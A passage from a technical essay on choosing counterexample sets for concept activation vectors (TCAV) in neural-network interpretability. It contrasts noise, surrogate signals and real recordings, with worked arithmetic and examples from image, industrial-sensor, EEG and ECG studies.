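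Noise is also harmless when it appears in both the concept examples and the counterexamples. Kim and colleagues tested whether networks relied on captions printed on pictures. They made examples of the "caption" concept by keeping the caption and shuffling all the other pixels. If the counterexamples had the same shuffled background but no caption, the two sets would differ only in the caption.

Comparing several concepts against one noise set can work too, provided the analyst compares the right quantity. For two concepts $a$ and $b$ and a shared counterexample average $\mu_n$,

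$$(\mu_a - \mu_n) - (\mu_b - \mu_n) = \mu_a - \mu_b ,$$

so the difference between their sensitivities doesn't depend on the counterexamples. In the table, "striped" exceeds "dotted" by 3 in both columns. TCAV scores discard this information because they keep only the sign of each sensitivity. Scaling each vector to length one can also upset the ranking if the original lengths differ.

The points above rest on argument and arithmetic. None of the studies discussed here compares image CAVs computed against noise with those computed against random photographs, using the same network and concept examples. An analyst could easily do this by adding a few sets of noise images to Captum's zebra example. Until someone reports such a comparison, the main reason to use noise is convenience, and random photographs are nearly as convenient.

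### How much the pool of photographs matters

Real photographs are not all equivalent either. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once with the 19,733 photographs in ADE20k and once with the 10,103 in Pascal. Both collections, which they call probe datasets, have labelled objects and supply the images that show a concept as well as the images that don't.

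The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08. "Ceiling" reached 0.27, "bag" 0.01 and "rock" −0.02. Two random directions in a layer of 512 numbers, the size of the last layer before the output in this type of network, typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero. The low cosines can't be due to poor classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the classifiers ranked an image with the concept above an image without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

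Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the two collections are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. By the estimate above, a theme that is 24 times as common in one pool as in the other leaves a different remainder in every vector. But the near-zero cosine may not be due to the pools alone, because classifiers fitted in large layers also pick up chance patterns in their examples. Even two halves of one collection would give vectors with a cosine below 1.

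The experiment replaced the concept examples along with the counterexamples, so it can't show how much of the change came from each. Nicolson and colleagues pointed this out, and their work on skin lesions partly addressed it by changing only the counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau's later analysis of sample size covers only the random variation from sampling within one pool. Adding more photographs from ADE20k makes the vector converge on the direction for ADE20k, not the one for Pascal.

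Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resembles the network's training data. By that standard, ImageNet photographs are a good default for a network trained on ImageNet, and noise is unsuitable for any network trained on photographs.

### Medical images

For a network trained on medical scans, holiday photographs are about as unusual an input as static. A classifier trained to separate scans showing a certain kind of lesion from pictures of beaches would be highly accurate, but its vector would mostly represent "medical scan", because it would include everything the scans have in common, such as the dark border, the colour of the tissue and the camera's lighting.

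Researchers in this field therefore tend to use counterexamples of the same kind as the concept images. Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, using other diagnostic signs as the counterexamples for each sign. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* draws its random sets from the same pool of skin images as its concept sets.

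The resulting accuracies can be low. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, classifiers for medical features did little better than guessing against random images. One likely reason is that many random lesions show the feature too. A theme that makes up 2% of the pool has almost no effect on the vector, but a feature present in half of all lesions has its contribution to the vector halved. Counterexamples labelled "absent" avoid this problem, but they raised accuracy to only 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which are easy to see and have no medical meaning, reached 80–90%.

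Those low accuracies are useful because they indicate that the network may not represent the medical features in a form that a linear classifier can find. With beaches or static as counterexamples, the same concept images would probably have given accuracies near 100%, which would have hidden this possible problem.

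## Why noise and arbitrary signals mislead on time series

*TCAV 101* says that counterexamples for time series should "represent meaningful contrasts", but it doesn't explain why noise would fail. Part of the reason is that subtracting the average for noise from the average for the concept examples leaves in the vector whatever real windows share and noise lacks. Sensor windows have many features in common, and some are so easy to detect that a classifier can use them alone to separate the windows from noise.

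### Shortcuts that have nothing to do with the fault

The water treatment plant mentioned earlier is a testbed in Singapore called Secure Water Treatment (SWaT). According to *ALGAN* (2023), its 51 channels come from 25 sensors and 26 actuators (pumps and motorised valves), all recorded once per second. A tank's level hardly changes in a second, so each reading is close to the previous one.

Suppose a channel has been scaled to variance 1, and neighbouring values have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the change from one step to the next is then

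$$\mathrm{Var}(x_t - x_{t-1}) = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1 - \rho) .$$

When consecutive values in a series have a correlation of 0.95, the mean squared difference between them is 0.1 times the variance of the series. In white noise, where each value is independent of the last, it is 2 times the variance, which is twenty times as large.

A single window is enough to show this gap. Suppose the values follow a bell curve and their correlation fades steadily as they get further apart in time. The squared change from one step to the next, averaged over 200 steps, is then about 0.10 for the signal, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 2.0 for noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 is 40 standard deviations above the signal's average and 6 below the noise's, so it would misclassify almost no windows.

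A convolutional network can measure roughness using a single filter in its first layer. The filter subtracts each value from the next, the network replaces negative results with zero, and a later step averages over the window. This average is about 0.13 for the signal and 0.56 for noise. A "valve stuck" vector could reflect only this difference in roughness. Windows with a working valve are just as smooth, so the classifier would put them on the "valve stuck" side too. Its near-perfect accuracy at separating signal from noise would not be evidence that the network represents the fault.

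Roughness depends on how often the plant records. If an engineer keeps only every tenth value of the same signal, the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.60 and the variance of the changes rises to 0.80. With one value per minute it is 1.91, almost the same as for noise. Slow sampling therefore weakens this shortcut, but others remain:

- **Frequencies.** A signal with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours has about 90% of its power in the lowest tenth of the frequency range, while white noise has 10%. Rotating machines concentrate power at multiples of the shaft speed instead.
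- **Links between channels.** As *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) explains, the SWaT controller may close an inlet valve once the tank's level passes a threshold. Noise channels have no such links. The roughness formula applies here too: if two flow meters on one pipe have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a variance of 0.1, against 2 for two noise channels. The plant has 1,275 pairs of channels, and one closely linked pair is enough.
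- **Discrete values.** SWaT's pumps are either on or off and its motorised valves open or closed, as *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (2021) describes. A number drawn from a bell curve practically never equals exactly 0 or 1.

These differences do harm mainly when the class score depends on them, and an experiment with phone sensors suggests that it often will. In *Multi-task Self-Supervised Learning for Human Activity Detection*, Saeed, Ozcelebi and Lukkien (2019) trained a network to tell original motion recordings from altered ones. They used eight alterations, including added noise, rearranged segments and swapped axes. They then froze the network's convolutional layers and trained a small classifier on top to recognise activities such as walking. This classifier performed about as well as networks trained on activity labels from the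 start, so features that detect an altered signal can also help with an ordinary task. The evidence is indirect, because an alarm network isn't trained to spot altered signals and may handle them differently.

### Faults that exist only against a baseline

Many sensor concepts are departures from what a system normally does. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack on SWaT meant to drain the first tank unnoticed. The tank's level reading stays at 700 mm for 20 minutes while the outflow pump runs. Each part of this recording can be normal on its own, since 700 mm can be an ordinary level, idle tanks give flat readings, and pumps often run. The combination is abnormal because the level should fall while the pump drains the tank.

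Let $b$ be the average activation for normal operation with the pump running, and $d$ the change that the missing response causes. The concept average is $b + d$, and the vector is

$$v = (b + d) - \mu_n = d + (b - \mu_n) .$$

The bracketed term is zero when the counterexamples are normal windows with the pump running, which leaves only $d$, but with noise as the counterexamples it contains the whole difference between data from a working plant and noise.

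What the concept means also depends on the baseline. Suppose the concept examples are windows with a tank level of 700 mm. They show a level that is too low if the tank normally stands at 800 mm, and too high if it normally stands at 600 mm. The vectors for these two cases point in opposite directions along the level axis.

Using noise also sets a baseline. Engineers usually rescale each channel so that its average over the whole record is zero, so noise with an average of zero makes that average the baseline. For a tank whose level spends half its time near 600 mm and half near 800 mm, the baseline would be 700 mm. A reading of 700 mm would count as no departure, even though the level only passes through that value.

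Drift and delay depend on a baseline in the same way. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high produces windows that could have come from an accurate one on a warmer day. A valve that takes five seconds to open is slow only if it normally takes two.

A network can still represent such concepts. *CENDRe* (2026), which extracts concepts from time-series networks, assumes a model can learn the absence of a pattern as readily as its presence. Its synthetic test data therefore mark both where a pattern occurs and where it is missing.

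*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* describes an extension of TCAV that can replace the activation at one moment with its difference from the activation a fixed time earlier. This partly supplies a baseline, because it uses the patient's own recent past to show whether the patient is moving towards a concept. But the classifier still finds the CAV in the same way, so the extension can't repair a vector computed against noise.

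### No ImageNet of signals

A broad random pool is an easy alternative to noise for photographs, but there is no comparable pool for time series. Prabowo and Salim (2025), in *There is No "apple" in Timeseries*, argue that the web covers most human concepts in pictures and text because people document what matters to them. People record time series to capture what pictures and text can't, and existing collections contain whatever was available, such as search trends, retail sales and measurements from cloud computers.

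*TimeNet* (Maritsch, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) converts datasets from many fields into one format, with about 1.5 million task instances so far. This makes it easy to draw random recordings, but a heart trace from intensive care is still a poor counterexample for a valve recording. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues applied TCAV to brain recordings in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, and they mention both the lack of a diverse collection of signals and the difficulty of making realistic random ones.

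Even recordings of the same activity can differ in sampling rate. In one dataset that Saeed and colleagues used, the phones took between 50 and 200 readings per second. A window of 400 readings lasts eight seconds at the lower rate and two at the higher. A correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values at 200 readings per second would drop to 0.81 at 50, and the variance of the changes from one value to the next would rise from 0.1 to 0.37. A classifier could therefore separate recordings from two phones in the same pocket by roughness alone.

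Differences in channel layout are a harder obstacle. The particle accelerator datasets in *SensOFormer* (2026) have from 1 to 1,754 channels. A network built for 51 channels can't read most of these recordings without some rearrangement, and the channel that records a pump's state in one plant may record a temperature in another.

Rescaling every channel to the same variance removes differences in units, but can also remove information. Prabowo and Salim point out that the absolute size of a signal matters a great deal for electricity demand but little for a microphone with adjustable gain. Similarly, an inverted heart trace indicates swapped electrodes, while inverting a sound wave makes no audible difference.

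### Ranking the substitutes

Surrogates are artificial signals that copy some properties of a real recording, which places them between white noise and the recording itself. Physicists use them to test whether a recording contains more structure than a few simple properties can explain. *Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) reviews how to make them. When surrogates are used as the contrast set, the properties they share with the recording cancel out, so the concept activation vector reflects only the properties they lack. A good surrogate would therefore remove the concept and keep everything else.

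| Counterexample | What it keeps | What it destroys | What the vector still encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Average and variance, if the analyst matches them | Everything else | "Looks like a recording" |
| Noise with the right spectrum | Typical smoothness and main frequencies | Waveforms, discrete values, links between channels | Real waveforms, on/off values and links |
| Phase-randomised copies | The window's own spectrum, and linear links if channels share phases | Waveforms, timing of events, discrete values | "Events have a shape and a time" |
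| Time-shuffled windows | The exact values, and same-moment links if whole time steps move together | Order in time | Smoothness and sequence |
| Channels swapped between windows | Everything within each channel | Links between channels | "The channels agree" |
| Real windows from elsewhere | The general character of a recording | This plant's scale, timing and wiring | "Comes from this plant" |

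The simplest way to generate noise with the right spectrum is to repeatedly multiply the last value by 0.95 and add a small random number with variance 0.0975. The result has variance 1 and exactly the same smoothness as the signal in the roughness calculation, so roughness no longer works as a shortcut. An analyst can fit a longer formula of this kind to a real channel. The output still won't show valves switching, and channels generated separately will be unrelated to each other.

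A random walk, which adds a random step to the last value, is a cruder version. *FactoryBench* (2026) replaces industrial data with random walks to check whether language models read the data when they answer questions about it. Each walk starts at the first value of the series it replaces. If a model scores as well as before, its answers can't have depended on the data. Random walks suit this test because they remove all the information about the machine's behaviour at once, but that also makes them poor counterexamples.

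**Phase-randomised copies.** A Fourier transform splits a window into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude $A(f)$ and a phase $\phi(f)$ that sets where its peaks fall. The analyst adds a random angle $\varphi(f)$ to each phase and transforms back:

$$\tilde{x}(t) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{ A(f)\, e^{i[\phi(f) + \varphi(f)]} \right\} .$$

The copy has the same power at every frequency, but the waves no longer line up to form the original shapes. *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that this can be undesirable for brain recordings, because doctors diagnose epilepsy partly from the shape of spikes. Losing the shape could be an advantage for a CAV whose concept is "epileptic spike", because the copy then lacks the spike but keeps the frequencies.

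A phase-randomised copy still shows the concept if the concept is defined by frequencies. Schwabedal, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Classification Problems of Noisy Signals*, made such copies of sleep recordings that a network had classified correctly. For wakefulness, light sleep (stage S1) and deep sleep (stage S4), the network assigned more than 80% of the copies to the original stage. If these copies were the counterexamples for a "deep sleep" vector, the examples and counterexamples would both show deep sleep, and most of the concept would cancel out. The network assigned a smaller share of the copies to the original stage for stage S2 and dream sleep, probably because these stages contain brief events that phase randomisation spreads across the whole window.

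Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, showed that adding the same random angles to every channel preserves all the linear correlations between channels. Using separate angles for each channel destroys those correlations. In *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion* (2013), a study of animals wearing GPS tags, treating the two directions of movement separately would produce too many large displacements. But shared angles don't preserve a rule such as "the valve closes above 800 mm", because a threshold is not a linear relation.

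Phase randomisation can bring back the roughness shortcut, because it treats the window as a loop whose end joins its beginning. For example, if a tank fills steadily over 200 steps and its level is scaled to variance 1, the squared change is 0.0003 per step, but the jump from the last value back to the first has a square of about 12. The method spreads this jump over the whole copy, which raises the average squared change to about 0.06, 200 times that of the original. Schreiber and Schmitz call this effect "crinkliness" and recommend trimming the recording until its ends match. They cut one series from 1,500 points to 1,350 for this reason, but a network that takes fixed-length windows leaves less room for trimming.

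*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes a further refinement that restores the original values. It replaces the copy's lowest value with the original's lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then corrects the spectrum and repeats both steps. A valve channel treated this way would be open for the same number of seconds as in the original, but at the wrong times.

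**Time-shuffled windows.** Shuffling single time steps keeps every value, including the on/off states, but neighbouring values become almost unrelated. This makes a smooth signal as rough as white noise, so full shuffling is worse than the two previous methods. Shuffling blocks works better because only the joins between blocks are rough. With ten blocks of 20 steps, there are nine joins, and the average squared change rises from 0.1 to at most about 0.19. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses block shuffles to keep short-term patterns while breaking up the long-range order.

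Shuffling leaves a constant signal unchanged. This was a practical problem in *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using 700,000 Person-days of Wearable Data* (2022), because people wearing motion sensors spend much of their time nearly still. Shuffling is also unsuitable for the SWaT attack, because the level is frozen at 700 mm and the pump runs throughout, so the shuffled window is identical to the original in both channels that define the fault. Phase randomisation also leaves a constant reading unchanged.

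The analyst can also **swap channels between windows**, taking the valve channel from one real window, the level from another and the flow from a third. Each channel is then smooth, has the right spectrum and takes only permitted values, which rules out more shortcuts than any of the methods above. But a stuck valve also breaks a link between channels, for example when a command to open is followed by no flow. Swapping breaks nearly all the links, so the concept windows, with only one broken, are the more consistent set. The vector may then point towards "the plant is consistent", which is close to the opposite of a fault.

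The value of real windows from elsewhere depends on their source. A second plant with the same sensors, sampling rate and controller would probably give better counterexamples than any surrogate. Recordings from a different kind of machine may be no better than noise, since the classifier can separate the two machines using differences unrelated to the valve.

For a fault in a plant, white noise and fully shuffled windows are the least suitable counterexamples. Noise with the right spectrum is better, and phase-randomised copies with shared phases are better than that. Block-shuffled and channel-swapped windows are better still if the concept doesn't involve the order or the links that they destroy. This ranking is based on how the signals are made. None of the studies discussed here computed CAVs against several kinds of surrogate and compared the scores. None of the artificial signals shows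 the plant responding normally, so none supplies the baseline $b$ for measuring a departure.

### When noise is the normal background

Noise is the right counterexample if it is what the system normally produces. For example, a vibration sensor on a machine at rest may record little except electronic noise. If the concept is "impact", noise with the same strength and spectrum as the sensor's own represents normal operation well, and subtracting it leaves the impact.

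Prabowo and Salim describe a wider group of such cases, including turbulence, diffusion and financial returns. In these fields, the probabilities behind a signal define it and the particular sequence of values doesn't matter, so a new random series with the same probabilities is as good an example of normal behaviour as a recorded one. This isn't true of a heartbeat or a pumping cycle, whose meaning depends on the order of events.

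The generated noise has to match the background closely. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the resting sensor and 1 for the counterexamples, the "impact" vector will partly encode "quieter than the counterexamples", although an impact makes the signal louder. Mains hum that appears in several channels at once would also have to be in the counterexamples. If the match is close enough, a classifier trained to separate recorded quiet windows from generated ones should do no better than guessing. An engineer who has enough quiet windows for this test could use them as the counterexamples instead.

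Gaussian noise exactly matches the background of a synthetic series if that background is purely Gaussian. Many synthetic series also have other signals in the background. The series in *CENDRe* combine slow waves with Gaussian noise and add the patterns of interest on top, so the proper counterexample is the waves and noise together.

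## Deciding what the concept should be contrasted with

Choosing counterexamples begins with deciding what the concept should be contrasted with. For example, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, can show theta waves, brain activity at about 4 to 7 cycles per second. Brenner and colleagues explain that theta activity generally goes with drowsiness, but it can be a sign of illness in a patient who is awake, and medication can also cause it. If the counterexamples come from alert people, a "theta" vector may mostly represent drowsiness. Counterexamples from people who are just as drowsy but show less theta would avoid this.

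### Four contrasts

If the concept examples are contrasted with a broad pool of real recordings, the vector captures what distinguishes the concept from recordings in general. This needs hardly any labels, only a large archive with the right channels and sampling rate. It works badly for concepts that are common in the archive, because the concept is then present in both sets and partly cancels out. It also works badly when the concept examples come from a different hospital or machine than the archive, because the vector also captures that difference.

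Contrasting a concept with other named concepts gives a relative CAV, which helps show which of several conditions the network has recognised. Kim and colleagues recommend relative CAVs for fine distinctions between related concepts. Brenner and colleagues think they may suit biosignals more generally, since varied archives of signals are scarce. The analyst needs labelled examples of every concept in the comparison but doesn't have to specify how the concepts differ.

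The drawback is that the score depends on the list. With $K$ concepts in equal numbers and a difference of means, the relative vector for concept $i$ is

$$v_i = \mu_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mu_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\mu_i - \bar{\mu}\right) ,$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all $K$ concepts. These vectors add up to zero, so for any one input their sensitivities do too. Some concepts must seem to lower the class score if others raise it, even when every one of them raises it compared with normal operation. Relative scores only rank the concepts within the list.

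For a fault or an illness, the natural counterexamples are recordings of normal operation, because the network has to recognise the condition as a departure from healthy behaviour. Someone must have judged these recordings free of the condition, and they must come from the same operating regimes as the concept examples. The vector will still encode anything that tends to accompany the condition, such as high load or medication, unless the normal recordings share it.

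Using the same signal without the concept as the counterexample comes closest to isolating what the concept adds. A simulator can produce both versions, as in Decker and colleagues' bearing vibrations. The analyst can also edit a recording, but the network may then respond to traces of the editing.

Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) address a similar risk in wearable data in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*. They split each signal into components that an expert would recognise, such as gravity and body movement in an accelerometer trace. An optimiser then removes as many components as it can without changing the network's output much. Removing every component of a heart-rate signal would leave a row of zeros, unlike anything in the training data, so they always keep a baseline based on the training average. Their method doesn't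 use CAVs, but the same decomposition could supply counterexamples by removing one component from a recording and keeping the baseline.

The four contrasts can give different sensitivities even when the analyst carries out each one correctly. Suppose a network scores EEGs for abnormality, eye movements have no effect on the score, and only a linear layer follows the layer under test. The sensitivity is then the average score of the concept examples minus the average score of the contrast examples. The eye-movement examples happen to come from mildly ill patients, so they average 2. A mixed hospital pool averages 3, windows with epileptic spikes 6, and healthy people's records 1. The sensitivity for "eye movement" is therefore −1 against the pool, −4 against spikes and +1 against healthy records. It is 0 against the same windows with the eye movements edited out.

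For the stuck valve, the choice looks like this:

| Question | Counterexamples | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it apart from plant recordings in general? | Broad pool of real recordings | Large archive with the same channels and sampling rate | The pool contains the concept or comes from another source |
| Which fault is it? | Other named faults | Labelled examples of every fault on the list | The score changes with the list |
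| How does it depart from healthy running? | Normal operation | Fault-free recordings from the same operating regimes | Load, season or other companions of the fault enter the vector |
| What does the sticking itself add? | Same signal without the concept | A simulator or a reliable way to edit recordings | The network responds to traces of the editing |

An engineer needs two vectors to test both whether the alarm network responds to a stuck valve at all and whether it responds more strongly to this fault than to others. The first vector can use normal operation as counterexamples, and the second can use other faults.

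### Concepts in brain recordings

To test how the contrast affects results on real time series, Brenner and colleagues ran most of their experiments twice, contrasting the concept first with random records and then with other concepts. They trained XceptionTime, a convolutional network for multichannel signals, to label EEGs as normal or abnormal. The recordings came from Temple University Hospital, 2,717 for training and 276 for testing. Each input was a 60-second window of 20 channels, each sampled 150 times per second, for a total of 180,000 numbers. The network labelled 85.1% of the test recordings correctly, close to the best published results for this amount of data.

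The researchers computed CAVs at the network's last four layers. Each concept set and contrast set had 75 samples, and they held back a third of each set to check the classifier. They drew new sets 100 times, averaged the TCAV scores, and used a t-test to see whether the concept scored consistently higher than its control. A concept that fails this test may have no effect, or it may lower the abnormality score.

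For the random records, they took the first minute of one recording from each of 184 patients who didn't appear in the network's training or test data. The concepts came from several sources:

- **Labelled events.** The Temple archive has labels for six kinds of event. Three are typical of epilepsy: spikes and sharp waves, periodic discharges on one side of the brain, and periodic discharges across most of it. The others are eye movements, artifacts (disturbances that don't come from the brain) and ordinary background. Each example covered only the stretch with the event. An epilepsy specialist also labelled four of these kinds in recordings of 45 patients in Aachen, leaving out the periodic discharges.
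- **Frequency bands.** The researchers tested five bands, measured in hertz (Hz, or cycles per second): delta runs from 1 to 3, theta from 4 to 7, alpha from 8 to 13 and beta from 14 to 30, while gamma covers everything faster. One version filtered real EEGs to keep a single band, and the other used simulated sine waves.
- **Age and sex.** These concepts used recordings of men, of women, of patients aged 60 or over, and of patients aged 30 or under.

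All three types of epileptic discharge were significant in all four layers when contrasted with random records. Eye movements, artifacts and background scored high only in some of the later layers. In the Aachen recordings, only spikes and sharp waves had consistently high scores. This is reassuring because the recordings came from another hospital with its own annotator. Among the frequency bands, only delta and theta were significant.

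The harmless events show the weakness of a broad pool. A minute of EEG usually contains ordinary background and often some eye movements or artifacts, so the examples of these events resembled the random records. Their classifiers were less accurate than those for the epileptic discharges, which made the vectors noisier. Brenner and colleagues suggest this noise as one reason for the stray high scores. Another is that an example of one event could overlap with a different event.

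When two concepts overlap, one remedy is to make the unwanted concept equally common in the positive and negative sets. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, a study of endoscopy images, some pictures of polyps also showed a surgical instrument. The researchers made instruments equally common among the positive and negative examples for "polyp", so that instruments would not distinguish the two sets. An analyst could balance eye movements across two sets of EEG windows in the same way.

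### What changed when other concepts replaced the random records

The three epileptic discharges stayed significant in all four layers of Brenner and colleagues' network when the other events were used as counterexamples. Eye movements and artifacts were the only harmless events in the Temple recordings to reach significance, and they did so in a single layer.

Comparing short events with each other makes the result for epileptic discharges more convincing, because it removes much of a possible confounder, the length of the examples. The event examples lasted only as long as the event, while the random records all lasted a minute, so the first set of vectors could partly represent short duration. The first of the four layers averages the activations down to 50 time points, regardless of window length. Each point averages 180 time steps for a one-minute window but only six for a two-second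 event, so the event's activations fluctuate more. Much of this difference cancels when all the sets consist of short events, and the discharges still scored high.

In the Aachen recordings, eye movements became significant in three of the four layers. Differences in equipment or labelling could explain this, but so could the shorter list of concepts. Suppose the average abnormality score is 5 for each kind of epileptic discharge, 2 for eye movements, and 0 for artifacts and background. On the Temple list, three of the five other concepts are epileptic, so the contrast set averages 3 and the sensitivity to eye movements is 2 − 3 = −1. On the Aachen list, only one of the three other concepts is epileptic, so the contrast set averages 1.67 and the sensitivity rises to +0.33, even though eye movements affect the network as before.

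The results for the frequency bands changed more. In the second comparison, theta was significant in all four layers, delta lost its significance, and alpha, beta and gamma scored high in some layers. An analyst who had run only the first comparison would have reported that delta matters and alpha doesn't, though the second suggests the reverse in some layers.

With a difference of means and a linear layer, switching to the relative contrast can't move alpha ahead of delta. Suppose theta raises the average abnormality score by 6, delta by 1 and the other bands by nothing. Delta's sensitivity then falls from 1 against random records to 1 − 6/4 = −0.5 against the other bands, because a quarter of its new contrast set is theta, another slow wave. This explains delta's loss, but the same calculation gives alpha a sensitivity of −1.75, and alpha actually gained. The gains must come from something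 this simple model leaves out, such as the classifiers' response to scatter or the nonlinear steps later in the network.

### "Theta" or "synthetic"?

Simulated theta waves had the highest scores of all in Brenner and colleagues' tests against random records, but this comparison mixes two differences. To simulate theta, the researchers chose a frequency between 4 and 7 Hz and gave every channel a sine wave at that frequency. They then varied each channel's amplitude and timing and added noise. Against real records, the difference of means is

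$$v_{\text{theta}} = (\mu_{\text{theta}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}) + (\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{real}}) ,$$

where $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is the average activation for simulated waves from all five bands and $\mu_{\text{real}}$ the average for the random records. The first bracket represents the frequency. The second represents everything that separates the simulation from a real brain, such as having one main frequency instead of many, and channels that largely rise and fall together. A network for abnormal EEGs might well respond to that, because some epileptic discharges also appear across most of the brain at once.

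The second bracket is the same for all five bands, so it can't by itself explain why only delta and theta were significant. Filtered real EEGs also gave similar results to the sine waves. However, filtering introduces its own confounder, because a recording reduced to its theta band has lost all other frequencies, and the vector also represents their absence.

The relative comparison, which uses the other simulated bands as counterexamples, is better evidence because both sets are synthetic, so the difference between real and simulated signals cancels out. Theta remained significant in all four layers, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on that difference. A useful further test would compare real records with strong theta activity to real records with little, from patients who are equally awake.

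### Why the results for age and sex are weak

Neither sex had a significant influence across the layers when contrasted with random records. Elderly patients' records had significant scores in the earlier layers tested, and scores for young patients' records peaked in the last. Brenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained slightly more elderly than young patients. They add that the classifiers for these concepts had very low accuracy, and they skipped the relative comparison because its accuracy was close to chance.

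A classifier that can barely separate two sets has mostly fitted noise in the sample, and its vector changes direction with each new draw. A high score may therefore be due to chance. A score near 0.5 doesn't show that the network doesn't use the patient's sex either, because the vector may point in the wrong direction.

Random records were also a poor contrast for sex, because if half of them come from women, half of the difference between the sexes cancels. Comparing women with men keeps the full difference and is closer to what an analyst checking for bias wants to know. Even that comparison stayed near chance, so the tested layers may carry little information about sex that a linear classifier can find with 50 training examples per set.

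In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) used the stronger contrast on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their counterexamples were random records that lacked the concept, so they compared women only with men, and patients over 75 only with younger patients. They trained 10 copies of a network and computed 10 CAVs in each, drawing new counterexamples for every CAV. They ignored layers where the concept classifier's accuracy was 70% or less.

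The concept "female" consistently raised the score for a normal ECG in both network designs tested, and "over 75" raised the scores for several heart conditions. Heart and brain recordings differ too much for these results to show what Brenner and colleagues would have found with a better contrast. Even when the counterexamples exclude the concept, the vector can also represent things correlated with it. Older people have more heart disease, so the "over 75" vector probably represents disease as well as age.

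### Resting brains and one-minute windows

In an earlier EEG study, *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) used counterexamples closer to normal operation. They tested a version of BENDR, a network pretrained on unlabelled brain recordings, that keeps the convolutional layers and leaves out the transformer. They trained it to detect seizures in 60-second windows, with a balanced accuracy of 73%, and to tell left-fist from right-fist movements in 4-second windows, with 83%.

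Madsen and colleagues wanted counterexamples that were random with respect to the concept, so they drew them from recordings of people at rest and from unlabeled stretches of an artifact collection. They used 50 random sets, with at most 40 examples per concept, and tested five points in the network. Resting recordings are a sensible baseline for fist movements because they show brain activity without the movement.

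The fist examples came from a different dataset than the counterexamples, so their vectors also contained the difference between the two datasets. But "left fist" raised the left-fist score and "right fist" lowered it. Both concepts came from the same dataset, so the dataset difference alone can't explain their opposite effects.

The researchers also defined concepts by brain area, such as "alpha activity in the right motor cortex". They estimated the activity in each area and compared it with the average for the same recording session. They used each window as an example for the area where alpha activity deviated most from that average, relative to its usual variation. Each concept is therefore defined relative to a baseline. These windows came from the resting recordings that also supplied many of the counterexamples, so differences in equipment should largely cancel out.

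The results fit what neurologists know about movement. The motor areas of the right hemisphere, which control the left hand, raised the left-fist score at all five points in the network. The same areas in the left hemisphere either lowered it or had no significant effect. The primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side.

For seizures, both kinds of periodic discharge scored high at nearly every point in the network, but spikes were significant only in its first part, the encoder. Brenner and colleagues, by contrast, found that spikes mattered in all the layers they tested. They criticise the earlier study's 60-second windows because events are often short and a long window can contain several kinds of event.

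The design of Madsen and colleagues' network supports this criticism. After the encoder, the network divides each window into four parts and averages the activations within each part. A one-second event fills only a fifteenth of a 15-second part, so averaging greatly weakens its effect. Periodic discharges repeat, so they probably fill much more of the window. This could explain why spikes stopped being significant after the encoder, although the two studies also used different networks and tasks.

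Madsen and colleagues' long windows have one advantage: the concept examples and counterexamples were equally long, so the vector couldn't encode window length. Brenner and colleagues' examples contain less unrelated activity but are shorter than their random records. Cutting the random records to the lengths of the events would combine the advantages of both designs.

### Recent work on heart recordings

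Studies from 2025 and 2026 on heart recordings use other contrasts, but they don't compare several contrasts on the same network and concepts. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a network that uses ECGs to detect weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. They contrasted nine ECG abnormalities with random records that excluded them. In the first of the network's four blocks, left bundle branch block (a delay in the electrical signal to the left side of the heart) scored 0.984, and five other abnormalities scored between 0.816 and 0.974.

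Excluding nine abnormalities probably leaves a fairly healthy pool, so this contrast is close to normal operation. It is suitable for testing whether the network treats these abnormalities as signs of weak pumping. It is less suitable for telling the abnormalities apart, because all nine vectors share whatever distinguishes an abnormal ECG from a healthy one, and this shared part could give them all high scores. A relative comparison would remove the shared part and show which abnormalities affect the network most.

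An analyst also needs to check which sets the software compares. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents a toolkit for explaining ECG networks and describes one example as comparing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. But the code lists both rhythms as target concepts, and the results score each one separately. If the software sets each rhythm against random records, the "atrial fibrillation" vector depends on how many of those records also show atrial fibrillation. Using sinus rhythm as the counterexample would remove that dependence.

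## Building a contrast set from a plant's normal operation

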